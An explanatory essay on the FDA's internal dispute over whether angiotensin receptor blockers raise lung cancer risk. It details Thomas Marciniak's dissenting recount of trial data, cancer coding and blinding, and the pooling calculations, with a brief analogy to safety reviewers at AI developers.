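# The FDA's 2013 dispute over blood-pressure drugs and lung cancer, and what it shows about safety dissent inside AI developers

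## What the FDA and its reviewer disagreed about

In June 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that angiotensin receptor blockers (ARBs), a class of blood-pressure and heart drugs, do not raise a patient's risk of cancer. Thomas Marciniak, a physician on the FDA's staff, thought the agency had counted cancer cases badly. He recounted them from individual patients' records, and his *Clinical Review* on ARBs and the risk of cancer (2013) reported about 24% more lung cancer among people who took the drugs. His superiors disagreed, and the FDA kept its official conclusion. The Wall Street Journal made the dispute public on 31 May 2013.

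### The drugs, the agency and the people

ARBs lower blood pressure by blocking the receptor for angiotensin II, a hormone that narrows blood vessels and makes the kidneys retain salt. Seven were on the American market in 2010, including losartan (first sold as Cozaar), valsartan (Diovan), candesartan (Atacand) and telmisartan (Micardis). Doctors prescribe them mainly for high blood pressure, heart failure and kidney disease caused by diabetes. *Risk of cancer with angiotensin-receptor blockers increases with increasing cumulative exposure* (Sipahi, 2022) cites a 2011 estimate that more than 200 million people worldwide were taking an ARB long term. One extra lung cancer a year for every thousand patients would be too few for a single doctor to notice, but across 200 million people it would come to 200,000 cases a year.

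The FDA keeps monitoring a drug after approving it, partly because slow harms such as cancer may not appear before the approval trials end. The agency collects reports of suspected harms from doctors and patients through a programme called MedWatch, follows the medical literature, and asks manufacturers for more data when something looks wrong. It publishes a notice when it opens a safety review and another when it finishes. If it decides the harm is real, it can require a warning on the drug's label or, in the worst case, seek to take the drug off the market.

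Marciniak was a medical team leader in the Division of Cardiovascular and Renal Products, which handles heart and kidney drugs for the FDA. Medical team leaders oversee the physicians who read companies' trial results and write the agency's clinical reviews. The FDA's *Manual of Policies and Procedures* (2004) told team leaders to discuss each review with its author before the author finalised it. If the two still disagreed, the reviewer was to record his or her own conclusions and the team leader was to write a separate review explaining the difference. Written disagreement was therefore a normal part of the job, but the authority to settle it for the agency belonged to more senior officials.

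Norman Stockbridge directed Marciniak's division and was his immediate superior during the dispute. Mary Ross Southworth, the division's deputy director for safety, worked on the official response to the cancer question and, according to the trade publication Formulary Watch, spoke for the FDA when it announced the result. Ellis Unger ranked above Stockbridge. Press accounts from 2013 call Unger acting director of the Office of New Drugs, but he signed *Office Director Decisional Memo* (Unger, 2015) as director of the Office of Drug Evaluation-I, a unit of that office.

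### The statistical terms

An adverse event is any harmful medical event recorded during a trial, whether or not the drug caused it. A lung tumour found in a patient's second year on losartan counts, and so does a broken wrist. Researchers had designed the ARB trials mainly to count outcomes such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths, so local investigators recorded many of the cancers only as adverse events, in whatever words they chose.

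Any one trial contains few lung cancers, so chance can easily skew the comparison between treated and untreated patients. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by combining the results of several studies into one estimate. FDA's *No increase in risk of cancer with certain blood pressure drugs* (2011) rested on a meta-analysis of 31 trials with about 156,000 patients. The calculation compares treated and untreated patients within each trial, then averages those comparisons, giving more weight to trials that carry more information. The result can therefore differ considerably from a ratio based on the combined totals. In the 2010 paper that began the controversy, 7.2% of the ARB patients and 6.0% of the others developed a new cancer, according to FDA's *Ongoing safety review of the angiotensin receptor blockers and cancer* (2010). Dividing those percentages gives a ratio of 1.2, whereas the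 pooled estimate was 1.08.

A meta-analysis can use trial-level or patient-level data. Trial-level data are totals for each arm of a trial, such as the number of lung cancers, usually tabulated by the company that ran the trial. For VALIANT, a trial of valsartan in people who had just had a heart attack, the FDA's meta-analysis used totals of 143 patients with tumours in the valsartan arms and 83 in the comparison arm. Patient-level data are the records of each participant, with dates, diagnoses and follow-up. Someone with access to these records can recount the totals. A record might show that a woman who smoked joined the trial in March and that her doctor noted a "lung mass" twenty months later.

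The relative risk is the rate of an event in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group, and 1 means no difference. It uses rates rather than totals because the groups can differ in size. VALIANT recorded 143 tumours on valsartan and 83 in the comparison group, but it had two valsartan arms and one comparison arm, all of about the same size, so the relative risk was 0.86, slightly in the drug's favour.

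Trials can only estimate a drug's effect, and a confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes that the data do not rule out at a stated level, here 95%. For all cancers together, the FDA calculated a relative risk of 0.99 with an interval from 0.92 to 1.06, so its data were compatible with anything from 8% fewer cancers on ARBs to 6% more. The 2010 paper had an interval from 1.01 to 1.15, which is entirely above 1, so its result was statistically significant, but only barely. An interval that includes 1 is weaker evidence of safety than it may sound, because the data still allow for harm up to the interval's upper end.

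### From the 2010 paper to the Wall Street Journal

Marciniak had been uneasy about one ARB, losartan, for years. In 2002 he reviewed LIFE, a trial that compared it with an older blood-pressure drug in some 9,000 patients, and noticed more lung cancers in the losartan arm. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. He put a table of the cancers in his review but did not comment on the lung figures because, as he told Southworth in a June 2010 email, "the signal is weak so I did not want to create a stir". Sipahi recounts that excess cancers also appeared in a candesartan programme in 2003 and in two telmisartan trials in 2008, and that the investigators attributed them, at least provisionally, to chance.

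Sipahi, Debanne and colleagues (2010) pooled the public data in *Angiotensin-receptor blockade and risk of cancer*, published in *Lancet Oncology* that July. They found a small increase in new cancers overall. Of the specific cancers they examined, only lung cancer was clearly more frequent. They asked for further investigation. Some of their figures came from the table in Marciniak's LIFE review. In an accompanying editorial, Steven Nissen, a cardiologist who had exposed problems with other well-known drugs, called for an urgent regulatory review.

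The FDA announced a safety review on 15 July 2010. It told patients to keep taking their medicine and listed the paper's weaknesses. In some of the trials, nobody had checked whether a reported cancer was new or had been there before the trial began. The paper included two of the trials that had first raised the suspicion, so its result was not a fully independent test. It also lacked patient-level data, which the agency said would have shown when each cancer occurred and what kind it was.

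That last criticism is awkward because the FDA then asked the drug companies for totals and carried out another trial-level meta-analysis itself. On 2 June 2011 it announced its conclusion that ARBs do not increase the risk of cancer. The new analysis covered about two and a half times as many patients as the paper the FDA was checking, and two other meta-analyses and a study of patients in ordinary care had also found no increased risk. British regulators came to the same view that December, in *Angiotensin II receptor antagonists* (2011), a notice to prescribers. But Marciniak complained that the totals had been counted wrongly, and pooling more of them does not correct that. He wrote that the FDA had never told the companies how to classify doubtful cases, and that its own lung-cancer count had left out reports that used the word "carcinoma".

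Marciniak proposed to start again from the raw data, and on 3 August 2012 he sent Stockbridge a written plan. Stockbridge's replies, which are in the FDA's file with Marciniak's plan and review, are civil but discouraging. He thought Marciniak had done well to anticipate his main concerns, but he did not think the result would justify some 90 days of one person's labour, and he wrote that "this project is not part of your assigned work". He added that if Marciniak found something anyway, his colleagues would be open to looking at it. Unger went further, writing that if the recount gave a relative risk of 1.3, he doubted there would be much enthusiasm for basing a regulatory decision on it.

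Unger's remark shows that the two sides disagreed about more than the numbers. Marciniak believed that patients and doctors ought to know about a risk increase of this size from drugs that people take for life and that have substitutes. Unger thought that a modest increase found in trials designed for another purpose would probably not be solid enough to act on, however careful the analysis. A better count could therefore answer Marciniak's question without changing Unger's mind.

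Marciniak did the work without official support and signed his review on 7 March 2013. He had found 16 large trials for which the FDA already had full data, and he used 11 of them for his main result. He also wrote in a memo to senior officials, "The FDA must act now." The *New England Journal of Medicine* blog post *Two FDA Officials Quarrel Over Safety of Angiotensin-Receptor Blockers* (2013) quotes the memo via the Wall Street Journal.

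The Journal published Thomas Burton's story on 31 May 2013. Burton described a rare rebellion by Marciniak, a reviewer who wanted to spend time on the safety of ARBs when his bosses wanted him to review applications for new drugs. Unger told Burton that Marciniak's concerns were a "diversion", that the analysis was not reliable, and that the agency had no reason to tell the public anything new. Marciniak had raised questions about several other major drugs before, and this history influenced the coverage. Fierce Pharma's *Feud at FDA as staffer's safety review bucks agency line* introduced him as an outspoken scientist who was "stirring the pot again".

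### Who overruled whom

Marciniak contested how the FDA had classified and counted the cancers, and he wrote a dissenting review (a written analysis by someone inside the organisation that reaches a different finding). The officials above him overruled him. Some retellings say that he overruled the FDA's official analysis, which he had no power to do. The FDA never withdrew its statement of June 2011. When it approved a new drug containing valsartan in July 2015, it put Marciniak's review into the public file, and FDA's *Other Reviews* recorded that Unger "does not agree with Dr. Marciniak's cancer assessment". By March 2022 Marciniak had retired and, according to The Hospitalist (2022), a magazine for hospital doctors, nobody had taken further action on his findings.

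The FDA overruled its reviewer, but the scientific question is still open. In 2022 Sipahi reported that the risk of lung cancer rose with the amount of ARB that trial patients had taken. Another later meta-analysis, *Angiotensin Receptor Blocker Associated with a Decreased Risk of Lung Cancer*, points the opposite way. Uncontrolled high blood pressure can also kill, and the cardiologists The Hospitalist interviewed agreed that patients should keep taking ARBs as prescribed, though they were divided about Sipahi's result.

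### Two questions for AI developers

An AI developer faces a version of this problem when it publishes a risk report, in which it argues for its estimate of how likely its models are to cause serious harm. A safety reviewer on its staff may think the developer counted the evidence wrongly.

Marciniak's methods gave others some reason to believe his challenge. He wrote down his rules before he did the pooled analysis, and he classified the possible cancers without knowing which patients had taken an ARB. He also left a signed document detailed enough for a colleague with the same access to repeat the count. But he had suspected losartan since 2002 and already knew some of the data, and Unger warned him in advance that critics could question any choice he made about which trials to include. A reviewer at an AI company who suspects a model of some kind of misconduct and then looks for it would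 face the same objection.

A reviewer's ability to check a safety finding also depends on who holds the data. Marciniak could recount the cancers because drug companies had given the FDA the patient records when they applied for approvals, and he didn't need their permission to open them. Sipahi, who worked outside the agency, had no such access. He wrote to the FDA in December 2013 to ask for the details behind its meta-analysis, and as far as he knows, the agency has never released them. At an AI developer, the nearest equivalent of a patient record is the transcript, the full record of what a model received, wrote and did in one test or use. The developer normally holds the transcripts and writes the risk report, and it also employs the reviewer who doubts the report.

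## Deciding which reports count as lung cancer

Before a cancer can enter the totals of a meta-analysis, several people have to describe it, code it and decide whether it counts. In the earlier example, a doctor noted a woman's "lung mass" twenty months into a trial. A coder at the drug company matches those words to a standard phrase, called a preferred term, usually from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). "Lung mass" might become "lung neoplasm". A neoplasm is any abnormal growth, harmless or malignant, so somebody then has to decide whether this one was malignant and whether it began in the lung. If so, and if the diagnosis falls within the dates the analysis covers, her case counts toward the lung-cancer total for her arm of the trial.

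A mistake at any of these steps changes the total, and a reader who has only the total cannot find the mistake. FDA reviewers therefore ask companies for the coding dictionary. McDowell and Smith's *Clinical Review*, a 2015 assessment of a new drug containing valsartan, describes the dictionary as a list of all the investigators' own terms and the preferred term matched to each.

For its official analysis of ARBs, the FDA asked the companies in August 2010 for the number of solid cancers in each arm of their trials, including skin cancers but not blood cancers. According to Marciniak's plan, the companies differed widely in how they coded cancers and decided which were new, and several had their own staff decide whether ambiguous growths were malignant. Novartis, which makes valsartan, started from a MedDRA list of 1,814 terms for malignant or unspecified tumours and removed 365 terms for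 blood cancers. MedDRA had no such list for lung cancer, so Novartis's medical reviewers chose the terms themselves. The company told the FDA which terms it had used, but this would not have helped anyone find a patient whose lung cancer had been coded under a term not on the list.

### The missing "lung carcinomas"

A carcinoma is a cancer that starts in the tissue lining or covering an organ, and nearly all lung cancers are carcinomas. MedDRA nevertheless has separate terms for "lung neoplasm malignant", for several stages of "lung carcinoma cell type unspecified", and for specific types such as lung adenocarcinoma. Marciniak charged that the FDA's lung-cancer count included cases coded as malignant lung neoplasms but left out those coded as lung carcinomas. In his 2013 review he wrote that the count was limited to "malignant lung neoplasm". If that is literally true, the count would also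 have missed adenocarcinomas.

He had raised the problem in a review of losartan in May 2012. By his account, the FDA statisticians admitted the error and in July issued an addendum that counted "lung carcinoma" but still left out "metastatic lung carcinoma". The addendum also risked double counting, because some companies had supplied trial-level totals for each term and the same patient could appear under both "lung carcinoma" and "malignant lung neoplasm". Without patient-level data, the statisticians couldn't tell how many people they were counting twice, so they calculated the lowest and highest odds ratios (a measure close to the relative risk) that the totals allowed.

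Marciniak's overview of the dispute is the only source for the admission and the addendum. It is hostile to the FDA's work and does not give the number of missing cases. Outsiders cannot calculate that number because, as Sipahi notes, the FDA never published the cancer rates for each trial. The charge also concerns only the lung cancer count. The FDA's main result was for all solid cancers together, and it could still have included cases missing from the lung count.

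More broadly, Marciniak objected to the FDA relying on the companies' tabulations at all. "Garbage in, garbage out," he wrote to colleagues, according to a shortened Wall Street Journal story carried by Fox News. His recounts show that the tabulations were incomplete, but not that they were consistently biased in favour of the drugs.

In LIFE, the company had reported 29 lung cancers on losartan and 12 on the older drug. It had counted cases that investigators reported as serious adverse events (broadly, events that killed patients or put them in hospital) and that coders filed as malignant lung neoplasms. When Marciniak counted every lung cancer in the trial's datasets, he found 45 and 36. The arms were about the same size, so the relative risk fell from about 2.4 to 1.25. Marciniak cited this drop as evidence that his method did not always make ARBs look more dangerous.

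The missing cases in VALIANT had less effect. Under its protocol, investigators were not to record most non-serious events. The hospital form had room only for the main reason for admission, which for someone with an undiagnosed lung cancer might be chest pain, and the death form had a box for cancer but no space for where it had started. Marciniak combined the adverse-event, hospital and death records and found 156 patients with tumours whom the FDA's analysis had not counted, an increase of about 70%. The totals rose from 143 and 83 to 248 and 134, and the relative risk from 0.86 to 0.93. He considered even the larger count too incomplete to use and left VALIANT out of his main analysis.

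Published totals could be even less accurate. A 2011 meta-analysis by Bangalore and colleagues reported seven cancers in RENAAL, a losartan trial in people with diabetic kidney disease. Marciniak asked Bangalore's group for their source and traced the number through an earlier meta-analysis to a paper that had counted only the cancers that led patients to withdraw. The trial's raw data contained 55 solid cancers, excluding brain tumours and the less dangerous skin cancers.

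### Marciniak's rules for counting

Marciniak revised his plan twice in August 2012 and kept a log of the changes. For each of his 16 trials, he planned to first identify which case report forms (which investigators fill in for each patient) might mention a cancer, since it could be recorded on a hospital, death or end-of-study form as well as an adverse-event form.

Two computer tools then picked out possible cases. One looked up the preferred terms in a table of more than thirty pages that assigned each term to a part of the body. The other searched the investigators' own words, because some datasets had no MedDRA codes and some codes were wrong. It looked for misspellings such as "kancer" and vague phrases such as "lung mass". Marciniak designed the searches to err on the side of including too many possible cases, and then read through the results himself.

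Some of the table's entries for tumours in or near the lung are:

| Coded term | Site assigned |
|---|---|
| Lung neoplasm malignant | Lung |
| Lung carcinoma cell type unspecified stage IV | Lung |
| Bronchial carcinoma | Lung |
| Metastases to lung | Unknown |
| Small cell carcinoma | Unknown |
| Carcinoid tumour pulmonary | Carcinoid |
| Pleural mesothelioma | Mesothelioma |

"Metastases to lung" means that a cancer has spread to the lung from elsewhere, such as the bowel or a kidney, so counting it as lung cancer would usually be wrong. "Small cell carcinoma" is harder to classify, because most such cancers start in the lung but the term doesn't name an organ. Marciniak classed it as "unknown" and so risked missing real lung cancers unless another record gave the site. A few other entries in the table look like slips. For example, it lists a malignant tumour of the nerve sheath under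 lung, and a malignant meningioma, a tumour of the brain's lining, under melanoma. These probably did little harm, since the table was only a first pass.

Marciniak settled most cases from the investigators' words and comments. For ambiguous ones, he checked the full case report forms. He later told The Hospitalist that he also followed up adverse events that might have been symptoms of cancer. Under the plan, he would treat a lung nodule as benign unless someone had called it malignant. For a lung mass, he would review every available record and consider it probably cancer if the patient had received radiotherapy. If the records still didn't settle the matter, he would count the mass as malignant if the investigator had rated the event serious or severe, and as benign otherwise. That last rule is a guess, and it could misclassify a benign mass as lung cancer if the event was serious.

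Marciniak also had to decide whether to count recurrences in patients who had already had cancer. The FDA's official figure was for new cancers, but his main count included recurrences. He argued that patients more often die of a recurrence than of the original tumour, and that many heart trials recorded only whether a patient had ever had cancer, not where it was. Analysts also count a heart attack during a trial when the patient has had one before. The choice matters less for lung cancer than it might seem, because in the nine trials that recorded where earlier cancers were, about 97% of the first lung cancers were new.

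Censoring rules determine when counting stops for each patient. Marciniak counted cancers from the day a patient was assigned to a treatment until the trial's common end date, even if the patient had stopped taking the drug. A cancer can make someone ill enough to stop taking a drug weeks before a doctor finds the tumour, so a count that ended when the patient stopped would miss it. He dated each cancer by its first clinical diagnosis. If the recorded date fell before the trial began, he checked whether it referred to an early symptom such as a cough. His cut-off still excluded tumours found even a day after the end date.

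Under the plan, Marciniak would also exclude a trial from the main analysis if more than 5% of its cancers came to light only at the end of the study or at death, or if he could not determine the cancer site for more than 5% of them. He would also exclude it if follow-up was incomplete for more than 10% of patients, a limit he admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

### What a bad count does to the relative risk

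The FDA could have missed lung cancers without missing an increase in lung cancer. Imagine a trial with 10,000 patients in each arm, in which 124 people on an ARB and 100 in the comparison arm actually develop lung cancer. The true relative risk is 1.24.

| What the count includes | ARB arm | Comparison arm | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every true case and nothing else | 124 | 100 | 1.24 | 0.95 to 1.61 |
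| 30% of true cases missing in both arms | 87 | 70 | 1.24 | 0.91 to 1.70 |
| Every true case plus 50 false ones in each arm | 174 | 150 | 1.16 | 0.93 to 1.44 |
| 44% missing in the ARB arm, 30% in the other | 70 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.39 |

If analysts miss the same share of cases in both arms, the ratio of the two totals stays the same. If they find a share *s* of the true cases and add *f* false cases to each arm, the relative risk they calculate is (124*s* + *f*) / (100*s* + *f*). When *f* is zero, *s* cancels out. But the confidence interval widens because there are fewer cases.

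False cases, by contrast, add the same number to both totals, which pulls the ratio towards 1 without ever reaching it. Lowering the ratio from 1.24 to just 1.05 would take 380 false cases in each arm, nearly four times the number of real cases in the comparison arm.

If the FDA left out "lung carcinomas" at the same rate in both arms, the omission by itself would therefore not have lowered a true relative risk of 1.24 to 1. It would have made the estimate less precise, so the FDA may have reported no evidence of a link when a full count would have been statistically significant. Marciniak showed that the FDA's lung count was unreliable, which is a good reason to redo it, but he still needed the recount to show an increase.

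Missing a larger share of cases in one arm than in the other can hide an increase, as in the last row of the table, or exaggerate one. If Marciniak's fuller counts included all the cases in the earlier ones, the company's LIFE figures had missed about 36% of the lung cancers on losartan and 67% of those on the older drug, which is why the ratio fell so far when he added them. In VALIANT the missing shares were much closer, about 42% on valsartan and 38% in the comparison arm. A drug can also affect which cancers doctors find. Some ARB trials used ACE inhibitors as the comparison, older blood-pressure drugs that often cause a cough. Marciniak speculated that the cough might affect how often doctors detected lung cancer. If it led to more chest X-rays, doctors would find more tumours in the comparison arm, and an ARB that raised the risk would look safer than it was.

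A total for all cancers can also hide an increase in lung cancer. In Marciniak's 11 trials there were about four and a half other solid cancers for every lung cancer. If each arm of the invented trial had 450 other cancers, and the drug had no effect on them, the totals would be 574 and 550 and the relative risk would be 1.04. A result close to 1 for all cancers is therefore weak evidence about lung cancer. When The Hospitalist asked Marciniak why his result differed from the official one, he gave another possible reason, unrelated to classification, which was that too many of the other trials might have exposed patients to too little of the drug.

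### Whether the classifier knew who had taken the drug

Unger objected that Marciniak might have counted too much, telling the Wall Street Journal that raw patient data could bring in ailments that doctors might not agree were cancers. Some of Marciniak's cases may well have been false, particularly where he relied on how serious an investigator had thought a lung mass was. But if the false cases fell evenly across the two arms, they pulled his result towards 1, and the real increase was larger than 24%. False cases could explain the increase away only if they were concentrated among patients on ARBs. Only about 34% of the patients he counted as having lung cancer were alive a year after the diagnosis, and the figure was similar with and without an ARB. This is some evidence that most of the cases were real, because survival would probably have been higher if many of the growths had been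 harmless.

False cases could be more common in one arm by chance, or because the person classifying them knew who had received the drug. Suppose that an ARB has no effect and that each arm has 100 true lung cancers and 40 doubtful masses that are actually harmless. A classifier who cannot see the treatment might call 20 of the masses cancer in each arm, giving 120 cases in both. A classifier who suspects the drug and knows who took it might count 30 in the ARB arm and 10 in the other. The totals would then be 130 and 110, a relative risk of 1.18. This could happen without dishonesty, because every one of those masses was open to doubt. A classifier who wanted to clear the drug could just as easily produce the opposite result.

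Marciniak had suspected losartan for a decade, so he needed more than most to classify the cancers without knowing which treatment each patient had received. He planned to delete the treatment codes from every dataset except one master file, classify the cancers from the stripped copies, and combine his classifications with the master file only when he had finished. He confirms in his review that he took this precaution, which is called blinding. It may not have been complete, because he warned in the plan that reports of serious adverse events occasionally name the treatment in the header or in a note at the end, and these reports were among the documents he used for unclear cases.

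It is less clear how well blinding protected the company totals. Sipahi reports that all 15 trials in a large industry-supported analysis, including LIFE and VALIANT, were double-blind, so neither patients nor investigators knew who was taking which treatment. The doctors who first recorded a "lung mass" in those trials were therefore unlikely to be favouring one arm. But the companies prepared their figures for the FDA years after LIFE and VALIANT had ended, when they could look up every patient's treatment. Marciniak did not report whether the staff who ruled on ambiguous growths had looked it up. He told Unger that the companies had billions of dollars of reasons to bias the results, which is a motive but not evidence that anyone acted on it.

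In his plan, Marciniak recommended that a second person with similar skills check the classifications, a check he thought would take about a day per trial. If the two could not agree, they could analyse both versions or bring in a third reader. But the methods section of his review mentions no second reader, so there is no measure of how often another physician would have disagreed with him about a lung mass.

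## Pooling the trials: the official and the dissenting calculation

Between 2010 and 2013, four analyses of ARBs and lung cancer drew on many of the same trials. Patients on ARBs had clearly more lung cancer than other patients in two of the analyses, but not in the remaining two.

### The four analyses

Sipahi's group began the controversy with *Angiotensin-receptor blockade and risk of cancer* (2010). They searched medical databases and the FDA's website for randomised trials with at least 100 patients and a year of follow-up. They looked at 60 trials, but only nine had usable cancer data and five had figures for lung cancer. *ARBs and risk of cancer* (2010), a set of expert comments in the *Cardiovascular Journal of Africa*, reprints the counts: 361 lung cancers among 38,422 patients on ARBs and 195 among 29,980 in the comparison arms. The pooled relative risk was 1.25. About 86% of the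 ARB patients in the paper's main analysis took telmisartan, so the result was weak evidence about the other drugs.

The FDA used the same limits on size and length, but it had the drug companies identify the trials. The trials included 84,461 patients on ARBs and 71,355 in comparison arms, and followed them for an average of 39 months. There were 1.82 new cancers per 100 patients a year on ARBs and 1.84 in the comparison arms. The relative risk for all cancers was 0.99, and it barely changed when the statisticians switched methods or used only the trials with a placebo. For lung cancer, a secondary question, the odds ratio (which closely approximates the relative risk here) was 1.07.

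The ARB Trialists Collaboration, set up to study new cancers in ARB trials, published *Effects of telmisartan, irbesartan, valsartan, candesartan, and losartan on cancers* (2011). The trials' sponsors gave it data on 138,769 patients in 15 trials. For all cancers, it calculated odds ratios for ARBs against ACE inhibitors (1.06), ARBs against a placebo or another drug (0.97), and an ARB plus an ACE inhibitor against either one alone (1.01 and 1.02). None was statistically significant. The Collaboration reported no excess of lung cancer.

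Marciniak counted 805 patients with lung cancer in the FDA's patient records from 11 trials. He calculated a pooled relative risk of 1.24, with a p-value of 0.003. If ARBs had no effect, a difference at least that large would turn up by chance about three times in a thousand.

| Analysis | Data | Trials and patients | Method | Lung cancer result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sipahi and colleagues, 2010 | Publications and the FDA's website | 5 trials, 68,402 patients | Trial-level relative risk | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.49) |
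| FDA, 2011 | Totals from drug companies | 31 trials, 155,816 patients | Trial-level odds ratio | 1.07 (0.89 to 1.29) |
| ARB Trialists Collaboration, 2011 | Data from the trials' sponsors | 15 trials, 138,769 patients | Odds ratios for each type of comparison | No excess |
| Marciniak, 2013 | Patient records held by the FDA | 11 trials, 85,925 patients | Relative risk from recounted cases | 1.24 (1.08 to 1.43) |

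### How stratified pooling works

Trials differ in length and in how many of their patients smoke, so adding up all the cases can mean comparing ARB patients in one trial with untreated patients in another. Stratified pooling, the trial-by-trial averaging that a meta-analysis uses, avoids this.

Marciniak used a standard version called the Mantel-Haenszel method. For each trial, let *a* be the number of lung cancers on the ARB and *c* the number in the comparison arm. Let *n₁* and *n₀* be the numbers of patients in those two arms, and *N* the number in the whole trial. The pooled relative risk is

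RR = Σ(*a* × *n₀* / *N*) ÷ Σ(*c* × *n₁* / *N*)

where Σ means adding up over all the trials.

In LIFE, 45 of 4,605 patients on losartan and 36 of 4,588 on the older drug had lung cancer. Multiplying each count by the other arm's share of the patients corrects for arms of different sizes. The first term is 45 × 4,588 / 9,193, or 22.5, and the second is 36 × 4,605 / 9,193, or 18.0. Their ratio is LIFE's own relative risk, 1.25. The correction hardly matters in LIFE, where the arms were nearly equal, but it matters a great deal in ONTARGET, the largest trial, where twice as many patients took an ARB as did not. ONTARGET's terms are 77.7 and 65.9, which give a relative risk of 1.18. Over all 11 trials, the first terms add up to 210.8 and the second terms to 169.9, a ratio of 1.24.

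The second term also determines a trial's weight. ONTARGET's 65.9 is 38.8% of the total of 169.9, so it has 38.8% of the weight. Marciniak printed each trial's relative risk and weight, but not a full table of cases. Because the weights are proportional to the second terms, the LIFE counts are enough to work out the counts for the other trials, and together they add up exactly to his totals of 497 and 308.

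| Trial | ARB | Lung cancers on ARB | Lung cancers in comparison arm | Relative risk | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONTARGET | Telmisartan | 232 | 99 | 1.18 | 38.8% |
| PRoFESS | Telmisartan | 67 | 63 | 1.07 | 18.5% |
| Name blacked out (probably ACTIVE-I) | Irbesartan | 49 | 40 | 1.22 | 11.8% |
| LIFE | Losartan | 45 | 36 | 1.25 | 10.6% |
| TRANSCEND | Telmisartan | 39 | 23 | 1.71 | 6.7% |
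| Val-HeFT | Valsartan | 24 | 18 | 1.33 | 5.3% |
| CHARM-Added | Candesartan | 15 | 10 | 1.50 | 2.9% |
| CHARM-Preserved | Candesartan | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | 2.9% |
| CHARM-Alternative | Candesartan | 10 | 4 | 2.50 | 1.2% |
| IDNT | Irbesartan | 4 | 3 | 2.62 | 0.6% |
| RENAAL | Losartan | 6 | 2 | 3.04 | 0.6% |
| All 11 trials | | 497 | 308 | 1.24 | 100% |

The highest ratios come from the trials with the fewest cases. RENAAL's 3.04 is based on eight cases and barely affects the average. Ten of the 11 trials had a ratio above 1, although only TRANSCEND's was statistically significant by itself. The method assumes that ARBs have the same effect in every trial. Marciniak tested for differences between the trials and found no more variation than chance would produce, but most of the trials had too few cases for the test to detect much.

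The FDA blacked out one trial's name and results before it published the review. The ten named trials have 76,909 patients, 9,016 fewer than Marciniak's total of 85,925. The missing trial is almost certainly ACTIVE-I, which tested irbesartan in people with an irregular heartbeat, because Sipahi's 2022 paper lists exactly 9,016 patients for it. The review once gives the total as 89,925, but this is a misprint. The total is 85,925 everywhere else in the review, which matches the sum of the two arms (46,911 and 39,014) and is consistent with the size of ACTIVE-I.

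### Why the raw totals give 1.34

Marciniak counted 497 lung cancers among 46,911 patients on ARBs (1.06%) and 308 among 39,014 other patients (0.79%). The ratio of these rates is 1.34. Someone who saw only those totals might think he had understated his finding or made an arithmetic error.

Nearly all of the gap between 1.34 and 1.24 comes from ONTARGET. Its investigators assigned patients in equal numbers to telmisartan, the ACE inhibitor ramipril, or both. Two of the three arms took an ARB, so ONTARGET supplied 36% of the ARB patients in the pool but only 22% of the comparison patients. Lung cancer was also more common in ONTARGET, affecting 1.15% of comparison patients against 0.69% in the other ten trials combined. This was partly because ONTARGET followed its patients for nearly five years, about twice as long as PRoFESS, the second-largest trial.

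To see how much this matters, suppose ARBs have no effect on lung cancer, so that in each row below, ARB patients and comparison patients get it at the same rate.

| | Patients on ARBs | Expected lung cancers | Comparison patients | Lung cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONTARGET | 17,044 | 197 | 8,576 | 99 |
| Other ten trials | 29,867 | 205 | 30,438 | 209 |
| Total | 46,911 | 402 | 39,014 | 308 |

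The totals now give 0.86% on ARBs and 0.79% without them, an apparent increase of more than 8% even though the drugs have no effect here. Raising the stratified ratio of 1.24 by that percentage gives about 1.35, almost exactly the crude ratio.

The crude lung cancer ratio was even further off in the 2010 paper, where ONTARGET made up a larger part of the pool. It was 1.44, against a stratified result of 1.25. Neither Sipahi's group nor Marciniak reported the crude ratio.

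### How much the recount changed

Marciniak's 1.24 does not independently confirm the 2010 paper's very similar lung cancer figure of 1.25, because his 11 trials include every trial behind it. (He counted the CHARM programme as three trials, and Sipahi's group counted it as one.) His recounted cases give about 1.22 for the trials behind the 2010 figure alone.

The results for some individual trials changed much more than the average did. In PRoFESS, the number of lung cancers nearly doubled, from 67 to 130, and the relative risk fell from 1.24 to 1.07. In TRANSCEND, the relative risk rose from 1.30 to 1.71. ONTARGET, which had the most weight, hardly changed, with 330 cases in Sipahi's group's analysis and 331 in Marciniak's.

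The trials that Marciniak added are a better check, because the 2010 lung cancer result did not include them. They are Val-HeFT, IDNT, RENAAL and a fourth that is probably ACTIVE-I. Together they had 83 lung cancers on ARBs and 63 in the comparison arms. Pooling them in the same way gives a relative risk of about 1.35, with an interval from roughly 0.98 to 1.88. Like the older trials, they suggest a higher risk on ARBs, but the estimate is too imprecise to establish one.

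Marciniak also varied his own calculation. Leaving out LIFE, the trial that had first made him suspicious, did not change the relative risk of 1.24. Counting only new lung cancers, in the nine trials where he could identify them, raised it to 1.32. When he put back four of the five trials he had excluded, all but VALIANT, it fell to 1.16, with a p-value of 0.026. Those four trials added about 15,000 patients, and to lower the average that much, they must together have had fewer lung cancers on ARBs than expected. The increase in risk is still statistically significant but a third smaller, so its size depends a good deal on Marciniak's rules for excluding trials.

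### The results with and without ACE inhibitors

Many of the patients in these trials took ACE inhibitors, either as the comparison drug or alongside the treatment being tested. Marciniak split his 11 trials by how much ACE-inhibitor use they involved. In the five with little use, the relative risk of lung cancer was 1.57 (interval 1.16 to 2.13). In the six with substantial use, it was 1.16 (interval 0.99 to 1.36), which is not quite statistically significant.

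If ACE inhibitors also raise the risk of lung cancer, comparing an ARB with an ACE inhibitor would hide part of the harm, and the five trials would give the better estimate. But the five trials had only 172 lung cancers in total, and the difference between 1.57 and 1.16 could be due to chance. Marciniak said it was unclear whether the difference was real.

In the counts that Sipahi's group used, all of the excess lung cancer in ONTARGET, the largest trial, occurred in patients who took telmisartan and ramipril together. Lung cancer occurred in 100 of the 8,542 patients on telmisartan alone and 101 of the 8,576 on ramipril alone, a relative risk of 0.99. Among the 8,502 who took both drugs there were 129 cases, a relative risk of 1.29 compared with ramipril alone. Carl Lombard, a biostatistician at the South African Medical Research Council, saw a similar pattern for all cancers in the telmisartan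 trials. He concluded in *ARBs and risk of cancer* that there was evidence of a risk when patients took telmisartan with an ACE inhibitor, but not when they took it alone.

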